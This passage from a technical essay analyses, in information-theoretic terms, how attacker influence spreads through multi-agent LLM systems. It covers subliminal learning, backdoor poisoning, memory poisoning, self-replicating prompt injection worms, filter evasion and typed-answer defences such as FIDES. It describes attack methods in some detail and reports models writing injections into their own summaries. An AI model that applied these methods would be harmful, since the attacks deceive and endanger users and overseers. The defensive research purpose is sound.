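The 2^k bound still holds here but gives no protection, because the trigger alone causes harm nearly every time. Testing the planner on every possible message could reveal a rule that responds to a simple yes, but would miss one that responds to a yes only after a certain date, or only to three in a row, unless the testers happened to recreate those conditions.

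An agent's permissions still limit the damage it can do. In Matsuoka's example, some agents can only draft text, so they cannot delete anything, although they may pass the trigger to agents that can. A model with no network connection can't send data out, whatever its weights contain. Matsuoka found laboratory demonstrations of the separate parts of the scenario, but no public record of a complete attack up to 5 August 2026.

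### Receivers that learn from what they receive

A message to a planner that does not learn from it can trigger only actions the planner's designer has already made possible, but if the receiver is a model that trains on its messages, the worst outcome could also involve any behaviour that training can teach it. Researchers have shown that such a model can learn unwanted behaviour from data that looks harmless.

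In *subliminal learning*, one language model, the teacher, passes a trait to another, the student, through data that has nothing to do with the trait. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, largely follow the original design:

1. They instruct the teacher to love a certain animal, then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
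2. They discard any reply that contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators, and keep 10,000 valid ones.
3. They fine-tune the student on those replies, which means training it a little further. The student never sees the instruction about the animal.
4. They put 50 differently worded questions about its favourite animal to the student, 100 times each.

In one experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, the share of answers naming the wolf rose from 8.9% to 50.4% after training, even though a filter had kept all words out of the training data.

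But this channel was wide. A three-digit number can carry almost 10 bits, so 10,000 lists of ten numbers can carry about a million bits. The filter restricted the format of the data, which kept out sentences about wolves but left a great deal of capacity for anything numbers can express.

Part of the signal seems to be in how often each number appears. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that matched only the frequencies of the first numbers in its lists. In small models from the Pythia family, this preserved 40–92% of the effect. In OLMo models it preserved only 5–36%, so the order and context of the numbers probably matter more there. According to earlier research described in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), the effect depends on the few positions where teachers with different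 traits would predict different tokens. Leaving those positions out of training removes most of the effect.

Students can pick up a teacher's behaviours as well as its favourite animal. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained teachers to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Their students saw only number lists, but answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name and 0.0% of prompts without one. Another teacher cheated at chess by tampering with the game, and its students attempted to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the model before training.

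Most of those students trained on both the numbers and the probabilities that the teacher gave to the possible next tokens at each position. When Dubiński and colleagues withheld the probabilities in the French experiment, they needed 4.5 million lists instead of about 90,000, and the rate reached only 17.0%. Both datasets would pass a check that allows only numbers, although the one with probabilities contains far more information per list.

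#### Does the student have to share the teacher's base model?

Cloud and colleagues found that the wolf-style experiment failed when teacher and student came from different base models, such as GPT-4.1 and Qwen. Their explanation was that two copies of one model start with the same weights, so learning to imitate the teacher's numbers also moves the student's other behaviour towards the teacher's. Dubiński and colleagues found the same limit when they used unrelated text to pass on a skill, counting letters. A student with the teacher's base model improved from 27.3% to 59.8%, while one from another family stayed at about 9%.

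Tang and colleagues have since shown that a shared base model isn't necessary, though it helps a lot when the student sees only numbers. When teacher and student used the same Pythia model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than every control, and the typical gain among them was 35 percentage points. When the models differed in both their starting weights and the order of their training data, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points. A shared model no longer gave a consistent advantage when students trained on the teacher's probabilities, which can include probabilities for the animals' names.

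The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a common shortcut that trains a small add-on instead of all the model's weights. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, although Tang and colleagues did observe it under full training in a small Pythia model. When Nief and colleagues removed the instructions they had used at the top of the prompt in training, the wolf's share fell from 50.4% to about 13%.

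Ordinary text carries hidden messages more dependably and leaves much more room for them. In *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a teacher model gave short answers to everyday questions while instructed to favour a target such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. The team deleted every answer that matched a long list of related words. A judge model that had been told about the attack then rated each remaining answer three times, and the team discarded any answer it flagged as even slightly favourable. The preference still reached student models from other families. After training on the Reagan data, Qwen3-14B named Reagan as its favourite in 96% of test answers and Llama-3.1-8B in 74%, compared with 0% for versions trained on clean data. For Gemma-4-12B, the figure was only 6%. Having another model paraphrase every answer did not reliably stop the attack either.

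An attacker may not need to write anything to do harm. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes experiments with *preference data*, which are pairs of answers with a label for the better one. A selection method scores each pair by how much an added instruction, such as one to flatter the user, strengthens a model's preference for the better answer. Training on pairs selected this way made several models more sycophantic or more misaligned than training on a random selection. An attacker using this method would influence the data only by choosing which pairs to keep. Each choice is one bit, but the choices on 50,000 pairs can carry up to 50,000 bits, and training on the result exposes a student model to all of them.

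Data that is harmless on its own can also become harmful when mixed with clean data. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which a teacher with instructions to speak German wrote 5,000 number lists for a user called Michael. A student trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists for other users, the student answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. They suggest that the clean lists make the name stand out as the feature that goes with German. A safety team that tested only the 5,000 lists would have missed this effect.

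### A few hundred poisoned documents

Developers train large language models on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how many planted documents it takes to create a backdoor. Each document began with normal text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Models of every size learned from 250 poisoned documents to produce gibberish after the trigger and otherwise write normally, but the attack failed with 100.

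The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not protect them from the poisoned documents. Those documents made up only 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data.

Although that share is tiny, the message is large. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which could carry roughly 7 million bits. Most of those bits are random gibberish, and the lesson is short, but a capacity limit has to count everything the attacker can send. Limiting the number of documents wouldn't be enough. Anthropic, which took part in the research, notes in its account of the study that an attacker who can get one web page into the training data could make the page longer.

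Later experiments conflict on whether the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data matters more. *SilentCall* (2026) supports the view that the number does. In its tests of a backdoor in a model that uses tools, no run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up 49% of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. The backdoor stayed hidden only if there was at least as much clean data as poisoned data. For the preferences in *Phantom Transfer*, however, the share mattered more, and 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. This may be because each of Souly and colleagues' documents demonstrates the whole backdoor, while each answer in *Phantom Transfer* contains only a faint tendency.

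The result also depends on what the attacker wants the model to do. *ToxScreen* (2026) reports that, in models with up to 70 billion parameters, the same kind of backdoor worked at some sizes and failed at others, with no clear pattern. For example, a backdoor that changed the sentiment of a model's answers worked at 8 and 12 billion parameters but not at 7 or 70 billion.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) gives some evidence on this for a different attack, in which posts in public discussions made models favour one name over another. After instruction training, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, and models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. All three models are very small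 by current standards.

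## How far does an attacker's influence travel through a chain of components?

An email assistant's planner might hand a task to a second agent, which saves a note that a third agent reads the next morning. An attacker who controls only the model that reads the email can therefore affect agents that never see it, and the designer needs to know how much influence remains after each step.

### The narrowest link in a chain

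Suppose an attacker chooses X, the text of an email. The quarantined model turns X into an answer Y, and the planner turns Y into an action Z. If the planner learns about the email only through Y, then Z can't carry more information about X than Y does. This is the *data processing inequality*, which Polyanskiy and Wu (2015), in *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks*, describe as the usual way of proving impossibility results in information theory. For a chain X → Y → Z,

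I(X ; Z) ≤ I(X ; Y),

where I is again mutual information. The inequality also works from the other end, so I(X ; Z) can't exceed I(Y ; Z) either. In a longer chain, the narrowest link limits everything after it.

The same rule applies to an attacker's influence. A planner that receives only a yes or no might write a 500-word message to another agent. That message could carry thousands of bits, but if everything else is fixed, the attacker can only choose between two versions of it.

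A narrow link protects only the components after it, so it protects the most when it is close to the untrusted text. If the planner reads free text from the mail and then sends an accounting agent a single "approve" or "reject", the attacker has 1 bit of influence over the accounting agent but may have complete control of the planner and all its tools.

### Networks and the minimum cut

Most systems branch, so an attacker may have several routes to a given component. McCamant and Ernst (2008) addressed this for ordinary programs in *Quantitative information flow as network flow capacity*. They treated a running program as a network of pipes, each with a capacity in bits, and computed the maximum flow from the secret inputs to the public outputs, giving a figure such as 17 bits.

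The maximum flow equals the capacity of the *minimum cut*. A cut is a set of links that separates the source from the target, so anything that travels from one to the other must cross it. If three links in a cut carry a, b and c bits, at most 2^a × 2^b × 2^c combinations of messages can cross, so the cut's capacity is a + b + c bits. Every cut limits the flow in this way, and the minimum cut gives the tightest limit because it has the smallest capacity.

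Consider an assistant with four components. A mail reader, which the attacker controls, sends data to a planner and a calendar. A mail writer sends replies to outsiders. In handling one email, the system uses each of these links once:

| Link | What passes | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Mail reader → planner | Yes or no | 1 bit |
| Mail reader → calendar | One of about a million combinations of date, time and guest | 20 bits |
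| Calendar → planner | Free, busy, tentative or away | 2 bits |
| Calendar → mail writer | One of eight status lines | 3 bits |
| Planner → mail writer | One of 1,024 stock replies | 10 bits |

The attacker can make the mail writer send at most 64 different emails. Three links cross the cut that separates the mail reader and the calendar from the planner and the mail writer, and together they carry 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 bits. This gives a tighter limit than the two links leaving the mail reader, which add up to 21 bits, or the two entering the mail writer, which add up to 13.

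No analysis based on these capacities alone could give a lower figure, because 6 bits can get through if the components in between relay them. One bit goes through the planner, two go through the calendar and then the planner, and three go straight from the calendar to the mail writer.

The cut also shows which changes would help. Removing the status lines would reduce the limit for the mail writer to 3 bits, while halving the calendar entry to 10 bits would not change that limit. The calendar is a separate target with its own cut, and the attacker can still write any of a million false entries to it.

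In *Quantitative Information-Flow Tracking for Real Systems*, McCamant (2008) applied the method to six real programs, three of them with more than 250,000 lines of code. He illustrates its use with the example of an online strategy game whose developer expects each round to reveal 1 bit about a player's hidden position. The tool measures 8 bits and identifies the line of code responsible, which contains a bug. Once the bug is fixed, the tool measures 2 bits, and the developer realises that the second bit is legitimate. McCamant also found a previously unknown bug in a real game of this kind.

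His figures apply only to the runs the tool observed, and they leave out anything an outsider could learn from timing or system resource use. A declared format sets a limit for every run, if an ordinary program enforces it on every link in the cut.

### When each step loses a little

The data processing inequality allows information to pass down a chain without any loss. If every step adds noise, the loss is unavoidable, and *strong* data processing inequalities measure it. They have the form

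I(X ; Z) ≤ η × I(X ; Y),

where η is a number below 1 that depends on how noisy the step from Y to Z is. For a link that flips each bit with probability δ, Polyanskiy and Wu give η = (1 − 2δ)². With a 10% chance of a flip, η is 0.64, so at most 64% of the information survives one step and about 1% survives ten.

This bound extends to networks. The share of the information that reaches the target is at most the probability that an unbroken path would remain if each component were kept with probability equal to its η and removed otherwise. Extra routes therefore help the attacker, and so does repetition. If the sender transmits the same bit ten times over the link with η = 0.64, the chance that at least one copy is kept is 99.996%, so the bound guarantees almost no loss.

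The decay also depends on the type of noise. *Dissipation of information in channels with input constraints* (Polyanskiy and Wu, 2014) shows that information falls exponentially along a chain of discrete noisy channels, but far more slowly along a chain of relays with a power limit and Gaussian noise, the usual model of a radio link.

More importantly for software, the exponential result holds only if no step allows error-free communication, but programs copy text perfectly. An agent that pastes a message into its own output has η = 1, so the message is unchanged even after a hundred such copies. Noise protects a chain of agents only to the extent that the agents rewrite what they receive.

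The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, in bits, can measure how much a component's output probabilities under attack differ from those in a reference case. Passing the output through a channel cannot increase this divergence. So if a component tries to steer a distant outcome, it shifts that outcome by at most as many bits as it shifts its own output.

The measured influence depends heavily on the reference case. Suppose the mail reader normally answers yes to one email in a million. An attacker who forces a yes has shifted its behaviour by log2(1,000,000), or about 20 bits, even though the answer has a capacity of only 1 bit. If the reference were a coin flip, the same yes would count as 1 bit, and if the mail reader never normally answered yes, the figure would be infinite. Capacity doesn't depend on the reference case because it ignores how often each message normally occurs. The 20-bit figure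 is still useful as a warning, because a planner that receives a yes once in a million emails has had very little practice at handling one.

### Routes that the diagram leaves out

A minimum cut is a reliable limit on the attacker's influence only if the list of links is complete. A designer could easily forget the calendar's reply to the planner, because the planner asks for it and the calendar looks like a passive record. Without that link, the designer would calculate a cut of 4 bits in the example and expect the attacker to be able to choose among 16 possible emails instead of 64.

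Even one-bit messages, stored in memory over many days, add up to a longer message if an agent later reads them together. Stored free text is worse, since one entry can affect every later task.

In *From Storage to Steering*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attacker's influence can travel through an agent's memory, using agents running GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They put a malicious rule about tool use into an agent's memory, erased the conversation so that any change in behaviour had to come from the memory, and then gave the agent a harmless task. The agents picked the wrong tool in more than 90% of trials and used tools in the wrong order in 53–69%. Neither error occurred when the memory was empty or harmless. The effect persisted after more than 30 rounds, and explicit corrections from the user did not remove it.

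A loop has a similar effect within a single task, because a component's output returns to it as input and each pass uses the link again. Agents that run out of room for text often summarize their work and continue from the summary. Willison (2026) describes a report that OpenAI caught some of its models writing prompt injections to themselves in these summaries during training, with no outside attacker involved. A designer who trusts the summary because the agent wrote it would leave this link out of the diagram.

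A pointer is a short message that leads the receiver to a longer one. A web address of 20 characters, drawn from an alphabet of 64, carries at most 120 bits, but the page at that address can be any length. The data processing inequality still holds, because the page arrives over a separate link from the web, but a designer who counted only the 120 bits would badly underestimate what the attacker could deliver. Even one bit can lead the receiver to the attacker's text if it determines which of two pages the receiver opens and the attacker can edit one of them. The remedy is to restrict what the receiver may fetch or count every page it can fetch as an untrusted input.

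Agents have already used public pages in this way. According to 极客公园's *互联网最古老的恐惧，被AI复活了* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters investigation, AI agents made more than 15,000 edits to a German programmers' wiki, and one of them left the name of another page to look for if administrators deleted the current one.

### Prompts that copy themselves

A prompt injection can spread if it makes each agent that reads it pass it on. Every link on its route must carry either a copy of the text or a pointer to one. A single link that carries only a yes or no answer stops the copying, no matter how easily the agents on both sides are manipulated, unless the receiving agent already has the text or its location.

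*Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) demonstrated Morris-II, a prompt that copied itself between email assistants. Each assistant stored incoming mail and looked up relevant messages when it drafted a reply. When an assistant retrieved an email containing the prompt, it put confidential user data and a copy of the prompt into its own outgoing message, which the next assistant then stored. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes another early experiment, Prompt Infection, in which malicious instructions spread directly through messages between models in one system.

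Many designs do not restrict what one component can send to the next. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) examined 15 academic schemes for trading with language models and found that 10 pass free text between roles.

Newer models can also copy injections. In September 2026, OpenAI published examples that its automated attacker, GPT-Red, had found in simulated environments. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) describes one agent that was asked to reply to an email and followed a hidden instruction to append the entire original message, which sent the injection on to the recipient. The examples, which used GPT-5.5 and research models based on GPT-5.4-mini, show a single agent making a copy rather than a chain of infections. OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulations.

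#### How fast they spread

Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, measured how an idea spreads over many hops between agents. They let an agent infected with the idea exchange messages with a clean one, then erased both conversations and kept only the files. If the clean agent had saved the idea along with instructions to spread it, the researchers later restarted it and introduced it to another clean agent.

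If an infected agent infects each agent it meets with probability p, the number of infections grows when it meets more than 1/p agents on average. Agents that had saved the text in a file that is part of their standing instructions infected the next agent 55% of the time, so meeting two others would be enough. Agents that had saved it in an ordinary file did so only 17% of the time and would need to meet about six. Most of these failures happened because the infected agent never passed the idea on.

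Because of this threshold, a partial defence can work when each agent has few contacts and fail when each has many. A filter that cut p from 55% to 2% would stop an outbreak among agents that each talk to ten others, but not among agents that each talk to a hundred. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* notes that existing defences lower the success rate at each hop without bringing it to zero, and it lists limiting how many agents each agent can message as one measure. If a link is too narrow to carry a copy of the attack or a pointer to it, p is zero for that link.

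The messages in these experiments also lost information, much as the theory of noisy chains would suggest. Agents tended to restate the idea in their own words, and some messages kept spreading after their original content was gone. One message about the importance of American technology became, after several hops, a note about the agents' dependence on Linux. The versions that survived best told each agent to copy the text word for word, which makes the link nearly error-free. *AgentWorm* (2026) reports the same weakness in a worm that stores itself in an agent's configuration file. When the model had to rewrite the text for each message, the meaning degraded, which limited how far the worm could travel.

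Papadopoulos and colleagues think the current risk is real but limited. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to spread any of the ideas they tested in this setting, but GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to the agent's instructions stopped almost all infections. In a separate test with a team of six coding agents, few agents adopted the idea when the infected agent could reach the others only through a single intermediary.

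Their attacks also failed on a local copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where unrelated posts diluted the message and agents trusted it less. They achieved moderate spread there only with Gemini 3 Flash, by having agents download a script that overwrote their standing instructions. Posts then only had to point to the script instead of carrying the whole text intact. On the real Moltbook, they found several attempts to spread ideas, but none were very successful.

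A false fact can spread through a chain of agents without a self-copying prompt. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* compares it to a made-up legal citation that lawyers repeat in good faith. Each agent correctly processes what it reads and passes the error on. Restricting a link to numbers blocks self-copying prompts but still lets a false share price through.

### Checks between agents

A designer can also inspect what crosses the links instead of narrowing them. *ChannelGuard* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) places a gate at each point where text passes between the user, models, tools and memory. The gate converts each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compares it with 20 known attack phrases. It blocks the text if any sentence is too similar to one of them, forwards only the first two sentences if the similarity is moderate, and otherwise lets everything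 through.

Hossain and colleagues prove that the gate's decision carries at most log2 3 (about 1.58) bits of information about the text, since there are only three possible decisions. But this figure is a poor measure of how much the attacker can send. They point out that the text the gate forwards after shortening is a separate channel and can carry more. The same is true of text that passes unchanged.

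Filters of this kind remove little capacity. If a gate blocked 999 out of every 1,000 of the 10^500 possible 100-token messages, the capacity would fall by only about 10 bits, from 1,660 to 1,650. The gate's usefulness therefore depends on which messages it blocks.

ChannelGuard worked well against the attacks it recognised. It blocked all 30 attacks hidden in tool results on each of five models, and it cut the success rate of direct prompt injections from 80% to 3% on one open model and from 77% to 10% on another. It made almost no difference when the attackers reworded their instructions to avoid the listed phrases. Their success rate fell from 63% to 60% on the first model and stayed at 57% on the second. Shortening was also unreliable, because an instruction in the first two sentences survives it. Only 41–77% of the user inputs that the gate shortened turned out to be safe, depending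 on the model.

An attacker can also divide an attack so that no single message looks suspicious. In *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), Arif, Lou and Zheng studied systems that split a user's request into parts and send each to a different agent. The attacker controls the request and has tampered with one agent's hidden instructions. Each half of the attack appears harmless, and the harmful behaviour starts only if the right part of the request reaches the tampered agent. The attack worked whether the agents formed a star, a chain or a branching network. Existing filters did not reliably stop it, because they examined each message separately.

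An attacker can split a secret bit m across two messages so that neither alone reveals anything about it. The attacker flips a fair coin to get a bit r, sends r by one route, and sends the XOR of m and r by the other. Each message alone is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever m is, but anyone who receives both can recover m.

Splitting a message in this way defeats inspection but not a capacity limit, because the minimum cut adds the widths of both links whatever the messages contain. For the attack that Arif and colleagues studied, though, the sum must also include the tampered instructions, which may be thousands of tokens long and were inside the agent before the user's request arrived.

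## Do typed answers stop prompt injection in AI agents?

A typed answer has a declared form, such as true or false, a number in a range, or one item from a fixed list. Typed answers keep an attacker's text from reaching the planner, and in published tests they have stopped every injected command. But an attacker who controls the quarantined model can still choose which permitted answer the planner gets. The published tests mostly left out the harm a false answer can do.

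### Sealed variables

The earliest of these designs lets almost nothing through. Besides the planner and the quarantined model, Willison's 2023 proposal has a *controller*, a piece of ordinary software that stores untrusted text and gives the planner only a name for it. If the user asks for a summary of their latest email, the three parts work as follows:

1. The planner tells the controller to fetch the email. The controller stores the text as VAR1 and tells the planner only that name.
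2. The planner asks for a summary of VAR1. The controller puts the real text into the quarantined model's prompt and stores the reply as VAR2.
3. The planner writes a message to the user that includes the name VAR2. The controller replaces the name with the summary and displays the message.

An instruction hidden in the email can corrupt the summary, but the planner never reads either one. Willison allowed one exception, for cases where the quarantined model sorts text into a fixed set of categories. Software can then check that the answer is exactly one of those categories and pass it to the planner. Later designs build on this exception.

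A planner that can't see what its tools return can do only data-independent tasks, whose steps can be planned without that data. Costa and colleagues give "complete the tasks due today in my TODO app" as an example of a request this rules out. They also classified the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an office, a travel service, a bank and a Slack workspace. The planner had to see what a tool returned in 5% of the office tasks, 10% of the travel tasks, about 43% of the Slack tasks and about 44% of the banking tasks.

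Sealed variables also don't protect the people and tools that receive their contents. In an example from Willison, an injected summary contains instructions for the user to paste encoded text into a website to get a funny picture of a monkey. The encoded text contains the user's private data. Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad", partly because one programming mistake could let untrusted text through to the planner.

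In 2025, Google DeepMind published CaMeL, which Willison welcomed as a fix for a flaw in his design. CaMeL translates the user's request into a program and checks at each step that data goes only where it should. These checks matter for a request like "Send Bob the document he requested in our last meeting", because the planner can write a good plan without reading the meeting notes, but the notes still determine which document Bob gets.

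### FIDES and the one-bit exception

FIDES, the Microsoft agent that labels data for trust and secrecy, hides less data from its planner than Willison's design does. It puts a value into a variable only if the value's label is more restrictive than the label of what the planner has already read. The planner can therefore read a trusted date in a message whose body stays hidden.

Costa and colleagues also add the value's type to its label. In the meeting-request task, the labels change as follows:

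1. The planner calls the mail tool. The three emails are untrusted, so FIDES stores them in variables, and everything the planner has seen is still trusted.
2. The planner asks the quarantined model whether the emails contain a meeting request and declares that the answer must be true or false. *Constrained decoding* enforces this by blocking, at each step of generation, every token that would break the declared format. FIDES stores the answer with the label "untrusted, true/false".
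3. The planner opens the answer. It has now seen untrusted data, but only a value of that type.
4. If the answer is true, the planner passes the event details to the calendar tool in another variable, without opening it.

A strict policy would block the last step, because the planner's decision depended on untrusted data. If the label includes the type, a policy can make an exception because the untrusted influence "is limited to 1 bit". If the planner had opened the body of an email instead, the label would be "untrusted, text" and the same policy would block the calendar entry.

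This exception covers only the decision to create an event. A policy can set separate rules for the event's details. For an outgoing message, for example, Costa and colleagues suggest requiring a trusted recipient but allowing untrusted text in the body. A designer could likewise let the assistant invite only people already in the user's contacts.

#### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues paired each ordinary task with attacks written with knowledge of the agent's tools. They compared FIDES with a basic planner that reads everything and with a planner that cannot look inside its sealed variables. All three used GPT-4o. The table gives the number of successful attacks, after manual corrections, and the share of tasks each planner completed when not under attack.

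| Planner | Policy checks | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Off | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic | On | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Sealed variables only | Off | 0 | 47.5% | 43.0% | 57.4% | 38.1% |
| Sealed variables only | On | 0 | 48.0% | 44.0% | 56.3% | 35.2% |
| FIDES | Off | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
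| FIDES | On | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

With the checks off, 21 attacks on FIDES succeeded because its planner could open an untrusted variable and then act on its contents. With the checks on, no attack succeeded, but FIDES completed only about 50% of tasks on average across the four settings. The basic planner completed about 84% with the checks off and 42% with them on. With the checks on for both, using a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, increased FIDES's lead over the basic planner from 8 to 16 percentage points.

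There are two reasons for some caution about the zeros in the table. First, Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every field that at least one AgentDojo attack targets, so the labels were correct by construction. A company that labels its own data has no list of the fields attackers will target. Second, AgentDojo counted three successful attacks against FIDES with the checks on, and the team removed all three after inspection. Their reasons for such removals included that the policy had blocked the action, that the policy allowed the action, or that the attack had changed some text without changing what the agent did. Changed text can still mislead whoever reads it.

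More importantly, this experiment did not test the one-bit exception. Costa and colleagues left constrained decoding out of the planner because most AgentDojo tasks didn't need it. The planner therefore could no longer take important actions once it opened an untrusted variable, however little the variable contained. That explains many of the failures in banking, where the user often asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. A yes/no answer would not be enough for all of these tasks. To pay a bill, for instance, the agent needs an amount and an account number, and an attacker could supply both.

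In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change their password if it found a suspicious transaction. The planner could see amounts and dates but not the descriptions, which were untrusted. Without the data it needed, it guessed that a large payment was suspicious and changed the password. This broke no rule, and an attacker had no influence over the decision.

### Letting through only numbers, true/false values and fixed lists

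Jacob and colleagues tested typed answers in a design they call *type-directed privilege separation*. The quarantined model may send the planner whole numbers, decimals, true/false values and items from a list the designer has vetted. It can combine several of these in one message, called a *handoff*, but free text can travel only in a sealed variable. They also call for a low limit on the length of any list, since a long enough list of numbers could spell out a message.

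They built three agents, each with a protected and an unprotected version.

The shopping agent searches a simulated website with about 1.2 million items for a product that matches the user's request. Anyone can write a review, so the quarantined model turns each review into two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for how relevant it is. The planner receives the median of each score and the number of reviews. In the attack, one review of the right product ended with an alert in capital letters claiming that the item was a federally banned substance and that the agent must leave the page.

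The calendar agent arranges a meeting by email. The quarantined model reads the other person's messages and returns a list of the times they suggest, chosen from fixed one-hour slots. A description of the meeting goes into a sealed variable. The attacker replied to the agent's email and asked for the user's calendar for the week, including all event descriptions.

The bug-fixing agent repairs real open-source software. Its quarantined model reads the bug report, explores the code, and returns one of about 50 bug categories, an estimate of the size of the fix, and a list of suspicious places in the code, given by file number and line number. Another model, which does not see the report, writes three repair plans from this handoff. A judge that has seen the report picks one, but can return only the plan's number. The coding agent then works from the handoff and the chosen plan. The attacker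 added a sentence to the bug report asking for an unrelated file.

| Agent | Model | Tasks solved, unprotected | Tasks solved, protected | Attack success, unprotected | Attack success, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The protection did not measurably reduce performance in the first two cases, where the planner's decision depends on a few facts that fit easily into the handoff. A list of free slots contains nearly everything the calendar agent needs. The bug-fixing agent succeeded about a third less often. Jacob and colleagues attribute this to the importance of natural-language explanations in bug reports. A line number shows where a problem might be, but a bug report usually also describes what the program should have done, and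 the handoff has no field for that.

The designer also has to choose the right fields for each job. Jacob and colleagues settled on theirs after considerable testing on a separate set of bugs. A general-purpose assistant, whose users may ask for anything, would need either a great many handoffs or some automatic way to write them, which the researchers leave to future work.

### False answers that fit the format

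The zeros in that table mean that no injected command got through. Jacob and colleagues exclude attacks that mislead the agent with false information, and they acknowledge that an attacker could make the quarantined model produce a misleading handoff. They consider this a separate problem from prompt injection because the planner is still doing the task its user gave it. The distinction is reasonable, but these attacks can still harm the user, for example by causing them to miss a meeting or install broken software.

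The calendar agent's quarantined model could report a slot that the other person never suggested, and the user would turn up to find no one there. The model could also put any text in the sealed description, which goes straight into the calendar. If the description contains a link to a fake login page, the user may click it.

The bug-fixing agent gives an attacker more opportunities. A malicious report could lead the quarantined model to flag a working password check as "incorrect conditional logic or predicate", one of the permitted categories. The coding agent would then try to fix code that wasn't broken. The attacker may also control the judge, which reads the same report, and so choose which of the three plans the agent follows. Jacob and colleagues describe the resulting patch as guaranteed to be safe. It is safe from injected instructions, but it could still make the software less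 secure.

The shopping agent is better protected because it takes the median of the review scores. Suppose nine reviews give a product scores of 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9, 9, 9 and 10. If an attacker turns the 10 into a 0, the median is still 8, whereas the average would fall from 8.3 to 7.2. The median helps only if the quarantined model reads each review separately, so that an injection in one can't change the scores of the others. An attacker who writes most of the reviews can still set the median, just as they could mislead a human shopper.

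The test of this agent would have caught some false answers, because it counted an attack as successful whenever the agent visited the right product's page and then bought something else. But the injected alert contained an instruction to leave the page, and an attacker who knew about the handoff would have asked for a low score instead.

When a model outputs only a verdict, a format check can't tell whether that verdict is right. *Clouding the Mirror* (2026) describes a defence for language models that detect phishing websites. One of its layers checks that the model's answer has the right structure, the required fields and permitted values. This stops an attacker from crashing the system with a malformed answer, but if a phishing page persuades the model to answer "legitimate", that answer passes the check. The defence relies on its other layers, including a lookup in a list of known brands,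 to handle such cases.

### What does the injection add?

Some false answers are possible without any injection. Anyone can email a request for a meeting they don't intend to attend, and an assistant that works perfectly will put it in the calendar. A useful question is therefore what an injection lets an attacker do that an ordinary email doesn't.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) turns this question into a formal test for leaks. The older standard, *noninterference*, requires that nothing an outsider sees depends on the user's secrets. A useful assistant fails this standard because replying to a meeting request with the user's free times reveals something about the calendar. Dongol instead compares the agent with a hypothetical *reference agent* that follows the same plan under the same rules but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is *relatively secure*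 if it leaks only what the reference agent also leaks.

More precisely, write A(x, s) for what an attacker observes when they send input x to the real agent and the user's secret is s, and R(x, s) for the same with the reference agent. Leaving out some technical conditions, relative security requires that

if A(x, s1) ≠ A(x, s2) for some x, then R(y, s1) ≠ R(y, s2) for some y.

If an attacker can tell two possible secrets apart with an injection, they must also be able to tell them apart through some honest use of the agent. The injected and honest inputs can be different. Suppose the user has authorised the agent to send their calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An injected "send your calendar" leaks nothing extra, because the attacker could have got the calendar by requesting a meeting. An injected request for a password reset code does leak something extra, because no email would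 make the reference agent send the code.

#### Leaks through the quarantined model

Dongol applied this test to 25 small example agents and proved each verdict in Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Three of the examples use a quarantined model, which reads the user's private notes together with an email from the attacker.

In the first case, the quarantined model writes a reply and the agent sends it. An injection can make the model quote the notes in the reply, so the agent can leak them even though its planner never sees the email.

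The second agent adds CaMeL-style tags. Any answer the model produces from the notes counts as private, and the system blocks private data from going to outsiders. This agent is secure, but it also blocks honest replies, because the model had the notes in its context when it wrote those replies.

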